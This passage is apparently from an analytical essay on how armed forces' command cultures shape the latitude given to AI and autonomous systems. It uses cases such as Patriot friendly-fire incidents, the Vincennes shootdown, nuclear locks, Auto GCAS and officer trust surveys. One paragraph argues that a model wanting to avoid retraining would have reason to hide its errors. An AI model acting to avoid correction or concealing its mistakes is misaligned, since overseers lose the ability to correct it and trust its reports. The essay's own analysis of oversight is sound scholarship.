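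The wording of an instruction also affects how much freedom a subordinate has. Harnly describes how Congress stopped the Air Force from retiring its A-10 attack aircraft with a law that was specific, immediate, lasting and easy to enforce, which left the service almost no discretion. The law that created the Space Force was vague about tasks and deadlines, so the Air Force could build the new service largely as it liked, even though it had opposed creating one.

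A lieutenant can act on a captain's one-paragraph statement of intent because both have been through similar schools and exercises. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, argue that a soldier could give the same kind of paragraph to a drone swarm if the algorithm and the soldier shared enough points of reference. The soldier would state the objective, purpose and limits, and the system might reply with the mission's probability of success. They want the Army to record how its officers make decisions so that machines can learn from the same cases.

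The Australian Army Research Centre's *Mission Command and Artificial Intelligence* adds that an AI system would have to explain its own intentions to the people and machines around it quickly enough to be useful. The essay also expresses doubt that machines can cope with the subtleties of human language. That doubt is less convincing now that language models can restate a commander's intent fluently. It is harder to know how a model will act on that intent when events differ from anything in its training. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that machine-learning systems are not reliably predictable in those conditions. This is a problem for mission command, which requires judgement when the plan no longer fits events.

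People can be unpredictable in strange situations too. A commander gets to know a lieutenant over months of exercises, but engineers can run a model through thousands of simulated exercises, and every copy of that version should have much the same tendencies. This is an advantage, though all copies also share any flaw, and the next update may change those tendencies.

Monitoring ought to work better on machines than on people. A drone can log everything it sensed and did, and it has no reason to resent an inspection. Officers do resent being monitored. *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age* (Coletta and Feaver, 2006) describes how they see their autonomy disappearing as civilians get better tools for watching them. But a headquarters with a thousand drones won't have enough people to read the logs, and if a drone has lost its link, its log arrives too late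 to prevent anything.

The comparison between armed forces and machines mostly fails for punishment, because a machine has no career or pension to lose. Its owners can retrain it or take it out of service, but this corrects the machine without deterring it, since only an agent that expects a penalty and wants to avoid it can be deterred. Building such an agent would probably be a mistake, because a model that wanted to avoid retraining would have a reason to hide its errors. Feaver holds that civilians can punish an armed force only if it accepts their right to do so. The nearest equivalent in a machine would be a disposition to accept correction.

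The people around the machine can still face punishment, and a supplier can lose its contract. Under Army doctrine a commander can delegate authority but never responsibility, so a captain would answer for a drone's mistakes just as for a sergeant's. Unlike the drone, the sergeant would also answer for their own mistakes. This gives officers a fairly strong reason to allow a machine less latitude than a person of equal ability, whatever their culture.

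### The drone at the crossroads

Suppose a battalion commander sends an unarmed aircraft to watch a crossroads until 18:00 and report any movement. The stated intent is to learn which way enemy fuel trucks go, so the battalion can block them before they reach a bridge. At 15:00 jamming cuts the aircraft's link. Ten minutes later the trucks drive east. The aircraft can do one of four things.

| Action | What the commander may gain | How it can go wrong |
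|---|---|---|
| Follow the letter and watch the crossroads until 18:00 | A record of anything else that passes | The trucks disappear |
| Follow the intent and go after the trucks | Their route, if the aircraft can report it in time | The aircraft enters airspace where friendly artillery is firing |
| Wait nearby and try to regain the link | A decision by a person who knows the wider plan | The jamming continues and the trucks disappear |
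| Return to base | The aircraft and its recording | Nobody is watching the trucks or the crossroads |

A human scout in the U.S. Army should follow the trucks, because the scout cannot reach the commander, the opportunity will soon be gone, and following them serves the commander's intent. Under the manual, the scout should also weigh the risk of disrupting the rest of the operation. This risk is larger for an aircraft, because other units plan around where it is supposed to be. German instructors who considered passivity worse than error would have agreed with the decision to follow.

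A force used to detailed command would want its staff to have decided beforehand what the aircraft should do. If the order named only the crossroads, the aircraft should keep watching it. If the staff had written a procedure for a lost link, the aircraft should follow that, which would probably mean waiting or going home. The force would treat chasing the trucks as a malfunction, even if the chase succeeded.

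The case depends heavily on the commander having stated the purpose. If the reason for watching the crossroads was that the battalion's own column would pass through at 17:00, an aircraft that followed the trucks would leave the column unprotected, and it would have been better to follow the order literally. The aircraft could also combine responses, climbing to regain its link while keeping the trucks in view, then following them for ten minutes inside an agreed area and coming back. A commander who trusts machines only a little might well accept that.

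Britain's forces practise mission command, but the lost-link procedures in their old manual do not include following the target. The manual lists circling or climbing to restore the link, returning to base, and flying to a safe area. This is only weak evidence that British officers would refuse machines any initiative, because the aircraft of the time could not have interpreted a commander's intent. The choice may also have had nothing to do with culture. A large drone is expensive and shares the sky with other aircraft, so any air force wants to know where it will go, whereas a cheap, expendable one can follow its target until its battery dies.

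If the aircraft carried missiles, the American rules would be stricter. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires a system to complete its attack within limits of time and place that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. The directive's 2012 version also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets after losing communications. So the Army orders a lieutenant who is cut off to act, while the Pentagon expects a weapon that can't finish within its limits to stop or get input. These defaults are opposite, in a military that officially prefers mission command, but the two rules don't strictly contradict each other. The Army's rule covers initiative in general, the directive covers the use of force, and the lieutenant also has rules of engagement.

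### China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine

Armed forces seldom publish what they require of AI, and diplomats write many of the public statements on autonomous weapons. For these four countries, how people command is usually easier to document than what the armed forces require of machines.

The Chinese military serves the Communist Party. Its units divide authority between a commander and a political commissar, and Party committees make the important decisions collectively. The military's own press is surprisingly frank in criticizing its officers. Dennis Blasko, a former American military attaché in Beijing, collected examples in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019). One is the slogan "five incapables", used to criticize some officers as unable to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the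 unexpected. These are roughly the skills that mission command requires.

Chinese doctrine clearly aims for what Jensen and Kwon translate as "intelligentized warfare". The documented limits on AI are mainly diplomatic. In 2022 China proposed at United Nations talks in Geneva that states should ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human involvement throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond human expectations. Few real weapons would have all five features. A natural inference is that Chinese leaders would like AI to make up for weak junior officers, a possibility the American analyst Elsa Kania raised as early as 2017. They might also distrust a machine whose reasoning a commissar can't inspect. In either case they would probably want headquarters, but not battalions, to be able to configure the model.

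**Russia.** *The Russian Way of War* (Grau and Bartles, 2016) describes an army whose lower-level commanders choose from a set of rehearsed drills and combine them quickly, while higher-level commanders have more room for creativity. The approach is centralized, but drills are fast and a tired officer can carry them out. Russia told the Geneva talks that people should keep control over autonomous weapons but that each state should decide what form the control takes, which commits Russia to very little. Its command habits might suggest a demand for machines that perform a few set tasks exactly. In wartime, however, front-line units and volunteers have modified drones without waiting for Moscow.

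**Israel.** The Israeli army has long valued speed and improvisation. Eitan Shamir's *Transforming Command* (2011) describes a form of mission command that grew there more from experience than from manuals, which fits Adamsky's view that Israelis tend to use a weapon first and write the theory afterwards. Shamir thinks this form of command later weakened.

The most contested evidence about AI concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. The Cove, an Australian Army professional discussion website, summarizes the dispute. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army relied heavily on AI-generated lists of targets and that operators approved some recommendations after about 20 seconds. The army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and rejected the reported figures. It said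 its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it".

The army's stated position therefore keeps the decision with people. If Abraham's sources are right, a system with almost no formal autonomy still had great influence over who lived and died, because automation bias and haste led people to defer to it. Saying that Israeli culture caused this would be an inference, since any army trying to attack thousands of targets would feel the same pressure to hurry.

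Much of Ukraine's demand for autonomy comes from units that lose drones to jamming every day. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) reported that autonomous navigation could raise a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Typically a pilot picks the target and the drone flies the last stretch alone. This gives the drone more autonomy but hardly any freedom to interpret an order.

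Palladium's *War by Other Means* reports that Ukrainians and Russians also get around jamming without autonomy, by steering some drones through thin fibre-optic cables, which limit the drones' range and mobility. Both sides have fielded fully autonomous drones too, and these have killed soldiers. The use of cables suggests that many units want a working link to a human pilot and accept autonomy when they can't have one. It doesn't show that Ukrainian soldiers want machines with initiative.

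### Who will give machines more latitude?

One prediction is that forces accustomed to mission command will give machines more freedom, because they already know how to state a purpose without prescribing the method. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues similarly that Western militaries may be especially well placed to use AI. The opposite prediction is that centralized forces will go further. A general who doubts that captains can understand an order may prefer a machine that takes orders directly and, as Palladium puts it, doesn't become tired or disobedient.

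The American rules count somewhat against the first prediction. The Pentagon requires senior officials to approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend a base or a ship. New lieutenants don't go through a comparable review. Trust between people who have trained together doesn't automatically extend to equipment, and in Feaver's terms there is no reason it should, because equipment lacks most of the safeguards that justified the trust.

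The second prediction has even less documentary support. Chinese complaints about junior officers are real, but China's public statements neither announce nor rule out using AI to bypass those officers. A leadership that distrusts its own captains may also distrust the engineers who build the machines. It could also use AI to watch the captains more closely without letting the machine make any decisions. Radio had a similar effect on the German army, where better communications let senior officers control their subordinates more closely.

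That could happen in mission-command forces too. In *One key to artificial intelligence on the battlefield* (C4ISRNET, 2019), Ben Jensen worried that algorithms were moving "choice and agency" away from individuals and asked whether this was irreconcilable with mission command. By 2025 he and Kwon had concluded that AI would augment mission command. They may be right about what the Army should do, but an officer who can see every squad on a screen will be strongly tempted to interfere.

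The war in Ukraine is the nearest thing to a natural experiment, and it supports neither prediction. The Russian and Ukrainian armies share a Soviet inheritance, though Ukraine's now relies much more on initiative from below. Both have fielded autonomous drones as well as drones guided by fibre-optic cable. Jamming explains this better than culture does. A commander gives up little by keeping a person in charge while the link to the drone holds, but when it fails, the choice is often between a drone that finishes the attack alone and one that misses.

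Culture may still affect the kind of latitude a force allows. A centralized force could let a machine make many decisions but not reinterpret its orders, as with a drone that finds and attacks anything in a marked area that matches a target list. A mission-command force might let a model revise a supply plan whenever the situation changed, yet forbid it to fire without approval. The drone would have more autonomy over the use of force than the model, but less freedom to act on a commander's intent. On this view, both predictions could be partly right, and "more latitude" is too vague to test.

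A drone's default settings for a lost link would make a better test. If several armies bought the same drone for the same work under the same amount of jamming, researchers could check whether the forces trained in mission command more often set it to follow the trucks.

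## What happened when armed forces took on earlier automated systems?

No armed force has published a comparison like that. But the United States has been automating parts of military decisions since the 1960s, and it has released enough documents to show what officers wanted from the machines and what they objected to. The cases include coded locks on nuclear weapons, automated air defence, uncrewed aircraft, and a system that takes the controls of a fighter jet when the pilot is about to crash. Because all of these cases are American, they are better evidence about the Pentagon than about armed forces in general.

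### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. Without the right code the crew can't arm the weapon, however sure they are of their orders. The crew therefore depends on whoever holds the code, but the lock provides no check on whether an order is lawful or sensible.

Civilians demanded locks on American nuclear weapons. By 1960 the United States had spread these weapons across allied bases in Europe, and a congressional committee worried that American control over them was weak. After reading the committee's report, President Kennedy stopped sending more. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, kept up the halt until plans for the locks were under way. Kennedy also wondered whether American control of the weapons "actually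 conformed to law". In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* of 6 June 1962, he committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands, including those held by American units.

Kennedy was asking, in part, for protection against his own officers. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had sent him a memo, which survives in a poor copy with *NSAM 160*, listing the possible aims of such a lock in rising order of technical difficulty. They included stopping a single deranged person, meeting legal and political requirements for American control, and preventing American or allied forces from using the weapons without authority at a time of high tension.

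The Joint Chiefs of Staff disliked the idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons. They argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and that the weapons in Europe were already safe enough for their purpose. Engineers at the Sandia weapons laboratory developed the locks in a hurry. The engineers first called them "prescribed action links", then switched to "permissive" because it sounded less restrictive.

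The Chiefs lost the argument over Europe, and by March 1963 the programme had the highest national priority, according to the U.S. National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). The Pentagon moved more slowly on weapons that stayed in purely American hands. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that in August the Pentagon put off deciding whether to fit locks to its Minuteman missiles until it had a feasibility report. The Navy's submarine missiles had no comparable locks until after the Cold War, partly because a submerged submarine might not receive a code.

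Kennedy's order on the locks covered only weapons in NATO commands, though people sometimes describe it as covering the whole American arsenal. A better-known story is that the launch code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros for years. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command chose the zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman. The public record doesn't settle the dispute, so the story is weak evidence that officers will quietly defeat a control they dislike.

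It is also hard to say how much the locks achieved, because nobody fired an American nuclear weapon without authority before they were introduced, and nobody has since.

### Air defence in crowded skies

The Navy's Aegis system combines a powerful radar with computers that track many aircraft at once and display them to a ship's crew, but it doesn't identify their type. The Army's Patriot missile system can automate more of the decision to fire. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

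Both services wanted speed because an incoming missile leaves a crew very little time, but neither had designed its system for the kind of airspace where it killed people by mistake. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the Navy's tools for telling friend from enemy suited the open ocean, and that its weapons often reacted faster than its sensors could evaluate a target. Patriot's automatic mode had an even less suitable origin. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) reports that an engineer from the contractor said its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft and airliners also fly.

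Few people in either service resisted. Admiral Carlisle Trost, the head of the Navy, objected to sending an Aegis cruiser into the cramped Persian Gulf, but the defence secretary approved it anyway (Cox, 2018, *The Fog of War*). In its 1984 guidance, the Army told units not to use Patriot's automatic mode. It became less cautious after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, without effect.

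On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. Just over seven minutes after the ship detected the plane, Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. Two missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

The mistake began when an operator picked up a military identification code, probably from an aircraft still on the ground, and attached it to the airliner. His equipment kept receiving signals from near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. From then on, several of the crew were certain they faced an Iranian F-14 fighter. One of them repeatedly reported that it was diving towards the ship and speeding up, but the Aegis computers recorded it climbing steadily through 12,000 feet. The officer advising Rogers on air defence had the altitude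 on a console in front of him and didn't check it.

Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress rejects data that doesn't fit what they expect. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. So the Vincennes is a poor example of sailors trusting a machine too much, though people often use it as one. The captain of the frigate USS Sides is a clearer example. He judged the contact to be an airliner but, according to Cox, didn't pass this on because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own.

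Accounts differ on whether the machine also misled Rogers. In Cox's version, Rogers asked about the airliner by a track number that the computers had since reassigned to an American jet, which really was descending. The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry ruled out a crossover of track numbers. Its reviewers also disagreed about how much the false reports of a dive mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that it was decisive in so little time.

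The Patriot failures of 2003 were closer to what critics of automation fear. In March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit mistook a British Tornado for a missile homing in on its radar. With less than ten seconds to decide, the crew fired and killed both airmen. Two days later, according to the AI Incident Database, a Patriot battery's radar targeted an American F-16, whose pilot assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at the battery.

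Commanders now wanted a second check before any shot. They told units to keep their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode. In April, radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the crews should prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot. The system had operated according to its settings, and the officer had no way to convey the intent of the order to it.

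Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that war hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas and probably stopped every one. It also found that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to this war, in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

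Culture played a documented part in this. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its operators, Hawley (2007) writes that Patriot units valued "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operators' training didn't cover this. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), crews had also spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of their skill at keeping track of everything else in the air.

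After the Vincennes shot down an airliner, Fogarty recommended no discipline for anyone. General Crist gave the air-defence officer a letter of censure, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn. *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, the title of Time's article, reflected the general thrust of the findings. It slightly understated the machine's part, since the large screens in front of Rogers couldn't show altitude in real time. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the displays and asked the Navy to train crews to identify airliners in a war zone.

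The Army board on the 2003 shootdowns was harsher and recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers brought to ready status. The Air Force, which controls the airspace, took away Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defence, and in 2017 it still required its own approval for every shot. The Army changed its procedures and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But it didn't lengthen the training much, and in a 2006 test of new software, crews still shot at friendly aircraft far too often. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its official label.

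### Drones in an air force of pilots

A crew on the ground flew the Predator drone through a satellite link. It circled for hours, sending back video, and from 2001 it also carried missiles. It made few decisions on its own, so its history is mostly about moving the pilot out of the cockpit rather than about autonomy.

Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted more of that video than the Air Force was supplying. In April 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates complained that getting more surveillance aircraft to the wars had been "like pulling teeth" because people were stuck in old ways of doing business. He was referring to resistance in the Air Force, which was led by pilots and treated even a drone as an aircraft for a pilot to fly, as its dispute with the Army over Sky Warrior showed.

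In June 2008 Gates dismissed the Air Force's civilian secretary and its top general. Grant (2020), in *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015*, attributes the firings to exasperated civilians and credits the firings with a change in drone adoption. Gates's official reason was that the service had mishandled nuclear weapons and parts. He may have had both motives, so the dismissals are an unreliable measure of how strongly pilots opposed drones.

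The Air Force then expanded its fleet, mostly with fairly simple aircraft. Grant, an Air Force officer, compared ten Air Force and Navy drone programmes and asked why the most capable designs never entered service, even though the services had the money, technology and need for them. Grant found that a service tended to adopt a drone when it had a clear military problem to solve and steady funding. Beliefs and habits strengthened or weakened that tendency but didn't decide the outcome alone. One of the rejected designs, the Navy's X-47B, landed itself on an aircraft carrier in 2013. The Navy later turned the planned follow-on, a strike and surveillance drone, into a refuelling aircraft.

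Pilots' control over drone flying has loosened slowly. In 2015 the Air Force announced that enlisted airmen would fly the unarmed Global Hawk, but it kept the armed Reaper for officers. It has since been developing uncrewed combat aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters, under the command of the fighters' pilots. Drones kept their own crews out of danger, but there is no good count of the lives saved or lost through the delay in getting more video to soldiers.

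### A jet that takes the controls

The automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, compares a fighter's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. The usual cause of these crashes is a disoriented, distracted or unconscious pilot in an undamaged aircraft. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 fatalities, and the system can prevent 98 percent of them.

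Engineers and safety officials pushed for the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) more than pilots did. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, says the system should activate only when it must to prevent a collision, and must then manoeuvre by itself. The designers ranked keeping out of the pilot's way above preventing crashes. The pilot can override the system but doesn't have to do anything to trigger it, according to *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored article in Defense One.

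Even so, it "met fierce resistance from the pilot community", according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides hosted by the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators. Some of that resistance was reasonable, because fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and a jet that pulls up without cause during an attack could expose its pilot to enemy fire. Pilots' pride in handling the aircraft probably contributed too.

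Pilots were only one reason for the delay. Work on the system began by 1983, but the Air Force didn't start fitting it to the F-16 fleet until September 2014. According to the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, the prototype worked in the 1980s, but computers in operational aircraft couldn't store enough data, and the Pentagon was finally persuaded by the money the system would save. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) studied the programme's history and examined culture, organization and the technology's capability together as influences on trust.

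The engineers won over test pilots by almost eliminating false activations and by making the pull-up resemble one that a pilot would fly. The system's results also did much to persuade pilots. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months of its introduction and that, when installation had only just begun, two other F-16 pilots died in crashes of the kind it prevents. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes another case, in which a trainee from an allied country blacked out under high acceleration and survived because the jet recovered itself.

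Lockheed Martin, the system's maker, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that it has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Before the system entered service, officials projected that it would save ten people and 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining life, DefenceTalk reported, so by the company's count it has already saved more people than expected. Counting saves takes some judgement, however. For the F-22, which uses a different version, the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves and Lockheed counts one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*.

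Adoption has since sped up. The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019, seven years ahead of schedule. The Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

### What went with acceptance

Auto GCAS had a narrow task, its operator could override it, engineers had tested it for years and it benefited the person using it. The other machines make it less certain that armed forces accept a machine when it has these four features.

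| System | Task | Operator's power to stop it | Testing before wide use | Who gained most | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear locks | Narrow | None, without the code | Hurried | The president | The Joint Chiefs objected, then had to comply |
| Aegis | Broad: tracking everything nearby | Full: the crew decided to fire | Suited to the open ocean | The ship's crew | Ready |
| Patriot's automatic mode | Narrow, in a sky full of friendly aircraft | Real, but only for seconds | Exposed errors that the Army left unfixed | Troops under missile attack | Ready, after 1991 |
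| Predator | Watching, later attacking | Full: the crew flew it | Went to war early | Soldiers on the ground | Slow until civilians pressed |
| Auto GCAS | Narrow | Full, if the pilot is conscious | About three decades | The pilot | Fierce resistance, then acceptance |

The nuclear locks and Auto GCAS both met resistance despite their narrow tasks. The Joint Chiefs objected to the locks, and pilots fought Auto GCAS for years even though its benefit to them was obvious from the start. Their opposition eased once the system stopped interrupting them without cause and began to save people they knew. Long testing helps only if somebody acts on the results. An override seems to help, but Patriot's was of little use to a crew with ten seconds to act.

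The resistance corresponds more closely to who loses a decision and who gains it. The locks moved a decision from commanders to the president. Drones moved flying from the cockpit to a room on the ground and threatened the kind of career that, in Rosen's account, determines which innovations last. Auto GCAS took control of the aircraft from the pilot. Aegis and Patriot, by contrast, made a crew's own weapon faster and took nothing from anyone senior enough to object. The human-factors specialists who worried about these two systems had little influence.

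This is a hypothesis at most, because it rests on only five machines, all of them famous. Readiness, money and immature computers partly explain the resistance in three of the cases. There is stronger evidence that a military's acceptance of a system is a poor guide to whether the system is safe. The Army embraced Patriot's automatic mode even though it had good evidence of the mode's faults, while pilots fought a system that would have saved some of their colleagues.

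### Where a language model differs

Engineers could list the functions of each of these machines, but they can't do so for a language model, which weakens nearly every lesson from Auto GCAS. The Air Force can judge that system by whether the aircraft hit the ground and how often it pulled up for no reason. There is no such test for a model that summarizes intelligence reports, and if it leaves out the one sentence that mattered, nobody may ever notice. A force could partly address this problem by approving a model only for specific jobs, such as checking parts orders against a stock list, and testing each job separately.

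Officers may fail to question a chatbot's draft, even though ignoring a draft looks easier than overriding a missile. The officer who advised Rogers could have looked down at the console but didn't, and experiments on automation bias also suggest that people can fail to make checks that are available to them.

People will probably also receive chatbots more as they did Patriot than as they did Auto GCAS, because chatbots help the user at once and, at least at first, take no decision away from a commander. If Patriot's reception in 1991 is a guide, early successes would improve their reputation more than any test, and officers might stop checking them around the time the work became harder. This is a guess based on one weapon, but the Army had the same guess in writing in 1992 and ignored it.

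A model's refusals have no close precedent among these machines. A nuclear lock keeps a weapon unusable until someone enters a code, so what will open it is known in advance. A model refuses based on the content of a request, and a small change in wording may change the result. For the user, this is more like a jet that automatically pulls up when the pilot meant to fly low. Pilots came to tolerate such interventions once they were rare and nearly always right. Officers may well expect the same of refusals, though it is far harder to agree on whether a refusal was right than on whether a jet was about to hit the ground. Nuclear locks are a better precedent for filters that a supplier controls, because both let someone outside the unit decide whether the tool works. An important difference is that the president controls the locks as commander-in-chief, while a software company has no command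 authority over the military.

Updates complicate any trust that a unit builds up in a system. Engineers spent about three decades on one function of Auto GCAS, while AI suppliers replace their models within months. Older systems also changed, though. Hawley describes how 25 years of upgrades gradually turned Patriot from a weapon that soldiers operated into one that they supervised, while the Army went on training them much as before. A force could require a supplier to repeat the acceptance tests before each update. When the Army tested Patriot's new software in 2006, however, crews repeated many of the errors of 2003, and the request to release the software to units mostly left those errors out.

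## What do officers and soldiers say they would trust?

Patriot crews trusted a machine too readily, and many F-16 pilots distrusted one that could have saved their lives. Researchers have since asked officers what they think of military AI, but their studies often treat three questions as one: whether officers trust the machine to perform as it should, whether they want their service to use it, and whether they act on its output, especially when time is short. An officer may doubt a targeting system but want it because the enemy has one, or praise it in a survey and then ignore it during an exercise.

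### Australian officers and the software they already had

For *Evolving towards military innovation* (2023), Neads, Farrell and Galbreath interviewed 17 Australian Army officers and one defence civil servant in 2020 about AI in command and control, the work of planning operations and directing units. They chose people from varied roles who had some part in innovation. Most interviewees accepted that AI could in theory help, for example by analysing terrain or finding weaknesses in a plan.

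Their doubts came largely from earlier software. The Army was on its third attempt to digitize command, a programme called LAND 200, which included new radios and a digital system for tracking friendly units. Most units' equipment had too little bandwidth to keep those positions current, so the system sometimes misled its users. Some officers ignored it or switched it off. One recalled a major exercise in 2017 where the commander insisted on using the system, but the headquarters staff couldn't get it to work usefully. They used it to brief the commander and did their real work another way. A usage report from that exercise would presumably have looked encouraging, even though the staff neither trusted the system nor relied on it.

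Several officers thought their superiors were pushing change too fast. "A couple of senior leaders have forced this on the organisation," one said of LAND 200. Others asked how they could trust algorithms they didn't understand, and some suspected the Army wanted AI partly to save on personnel. One officer said commanders "are not comfortable if the decision-making process is not theirs", which fits the earlier pattern of resistance to machines that take decisions away from people.

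The officers also disagreed about mission command, which is official Australian doctrine. Digital systems had given headquarters more information and bigger staffs, and some officers thought this encouraged micromanagement. Supporters of AI replied that commanders delegate to people they consider competent, so machines that made junior units more capable might lead to more delegation. Both sides broadly wanted faster operations and differed mainly over whether the Army could get the technology to deliver them.

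Eighteen people can't represent an army, and these were interviewed two years before ChatGPT appeared. But interviews can show why someone distrusts a machine, unlike a rating from one to five. Neads and colleagues also show that culture alone doesn't explain the officers' scepticism, which owed a lot to bad experiences with particular equipment. If other armies are similar, many of their demands on AI will be mundane, such as that it work with their existing radios and exchange data with their existing systems.

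### Supporting a machine without trusting it

The clearest evidence that officers' trust in military AI differs from their support for it comes from a survey that Lushenko (2023) reports in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*. The survey was held in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which teach the officers from whom the services pick their generals and admirals. Each officer read one scenario about military AI, then rated their trust in it and support for it from one to five. Four versions of the scenario varied whether the AI made tactical or strategic decisions and whether a human or a machine had oversight. A fifth, the baseline, left these details out.

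Officers' trust was 18.8 percent below the baseline for strategic AI under machine oversight and 10.5 percent below it for strategic AI under human oversight. Their support was highest for tactical AI under machine oversight, at about 6.5 percent above the baseline, and they supported this version significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they expect such systems to shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it, which their leaders consider essential against a strong enemy. Officers may therefore feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare they don't much like.

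This is only suggestive, because the officers were a convenience sample and a rating of four for support may not mean the same as a four for trust. Lushenko also describes tactical AI under machine oversight in two ways, as weapons that choose targets without a human and as machines that direct human soldiers, and an officer might support one but strongly oppose the other.

Another experiment at the same colleges that month covered only trust, but in more detail. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) showed each officer nine imaginary technologies for a large war against a strong enemy. Each technology had nine features, including its precision, its degree of autonomy and the number of civilians who died. Software varied these features at random so that Lushenko could estimate the effect of each one on trust separately. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports nearly 100 high-quality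 responses.

| Change in the scenario | Effect on trust, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| From the fewest civilian deaths to the most | −0.31 |
| From moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 |
| From shared human and machine control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| From no regulation to international regulation | +0.09 |
| From strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| From a medium to a high contribution to the mission | +0.05 |

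Civilian deaths lowered officers' trust more than three times as much as full autonomy did. Officers trusted AI under shared control most, more than AI that a person operated manually, so they weren't simply asking for as little autonomy as possible. Trust in fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, slightly above the midpoint, while trust at the highest level of civilian deaths averaged 0.47. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but conceded that AI was a big part of the future.

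Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no measurable difference. This counts against the idea that rivalry makes officers less demanding, although in the other survey those who feared falling behind in an arms race tended to trust AI more. International and American regulation produced almost identical levels of trust, 0.67 and 0.66, so officers evidently don't resent every outside limit on a machine. But rules agreed by governments are different from limits written by a software company, and the nine features included neither company limits nor a machine's readiness to decline an order.

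These results seem safer to read as evidence about AI on the battlefield. The scenario described Army forces adopting a new technology in a war, and the 2024 summary presented the survey that way. The 2026 article instead treats the results as evidence about AI that advises on strategy. Lushenko also acknowledges that the survey could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

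In November 2023 Lushenko extended the experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares American students to become officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and would accept less accurate systems, particularly when they contributed most to the mission. It is hard to say why, because the two groups differ in age, rank and experience. The demand for precision may weaken as these cadets are promoted if the difference is generational, but if it comes from inexperience, they will probably come to resemble their superiors.

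### Following a machine's bad advice

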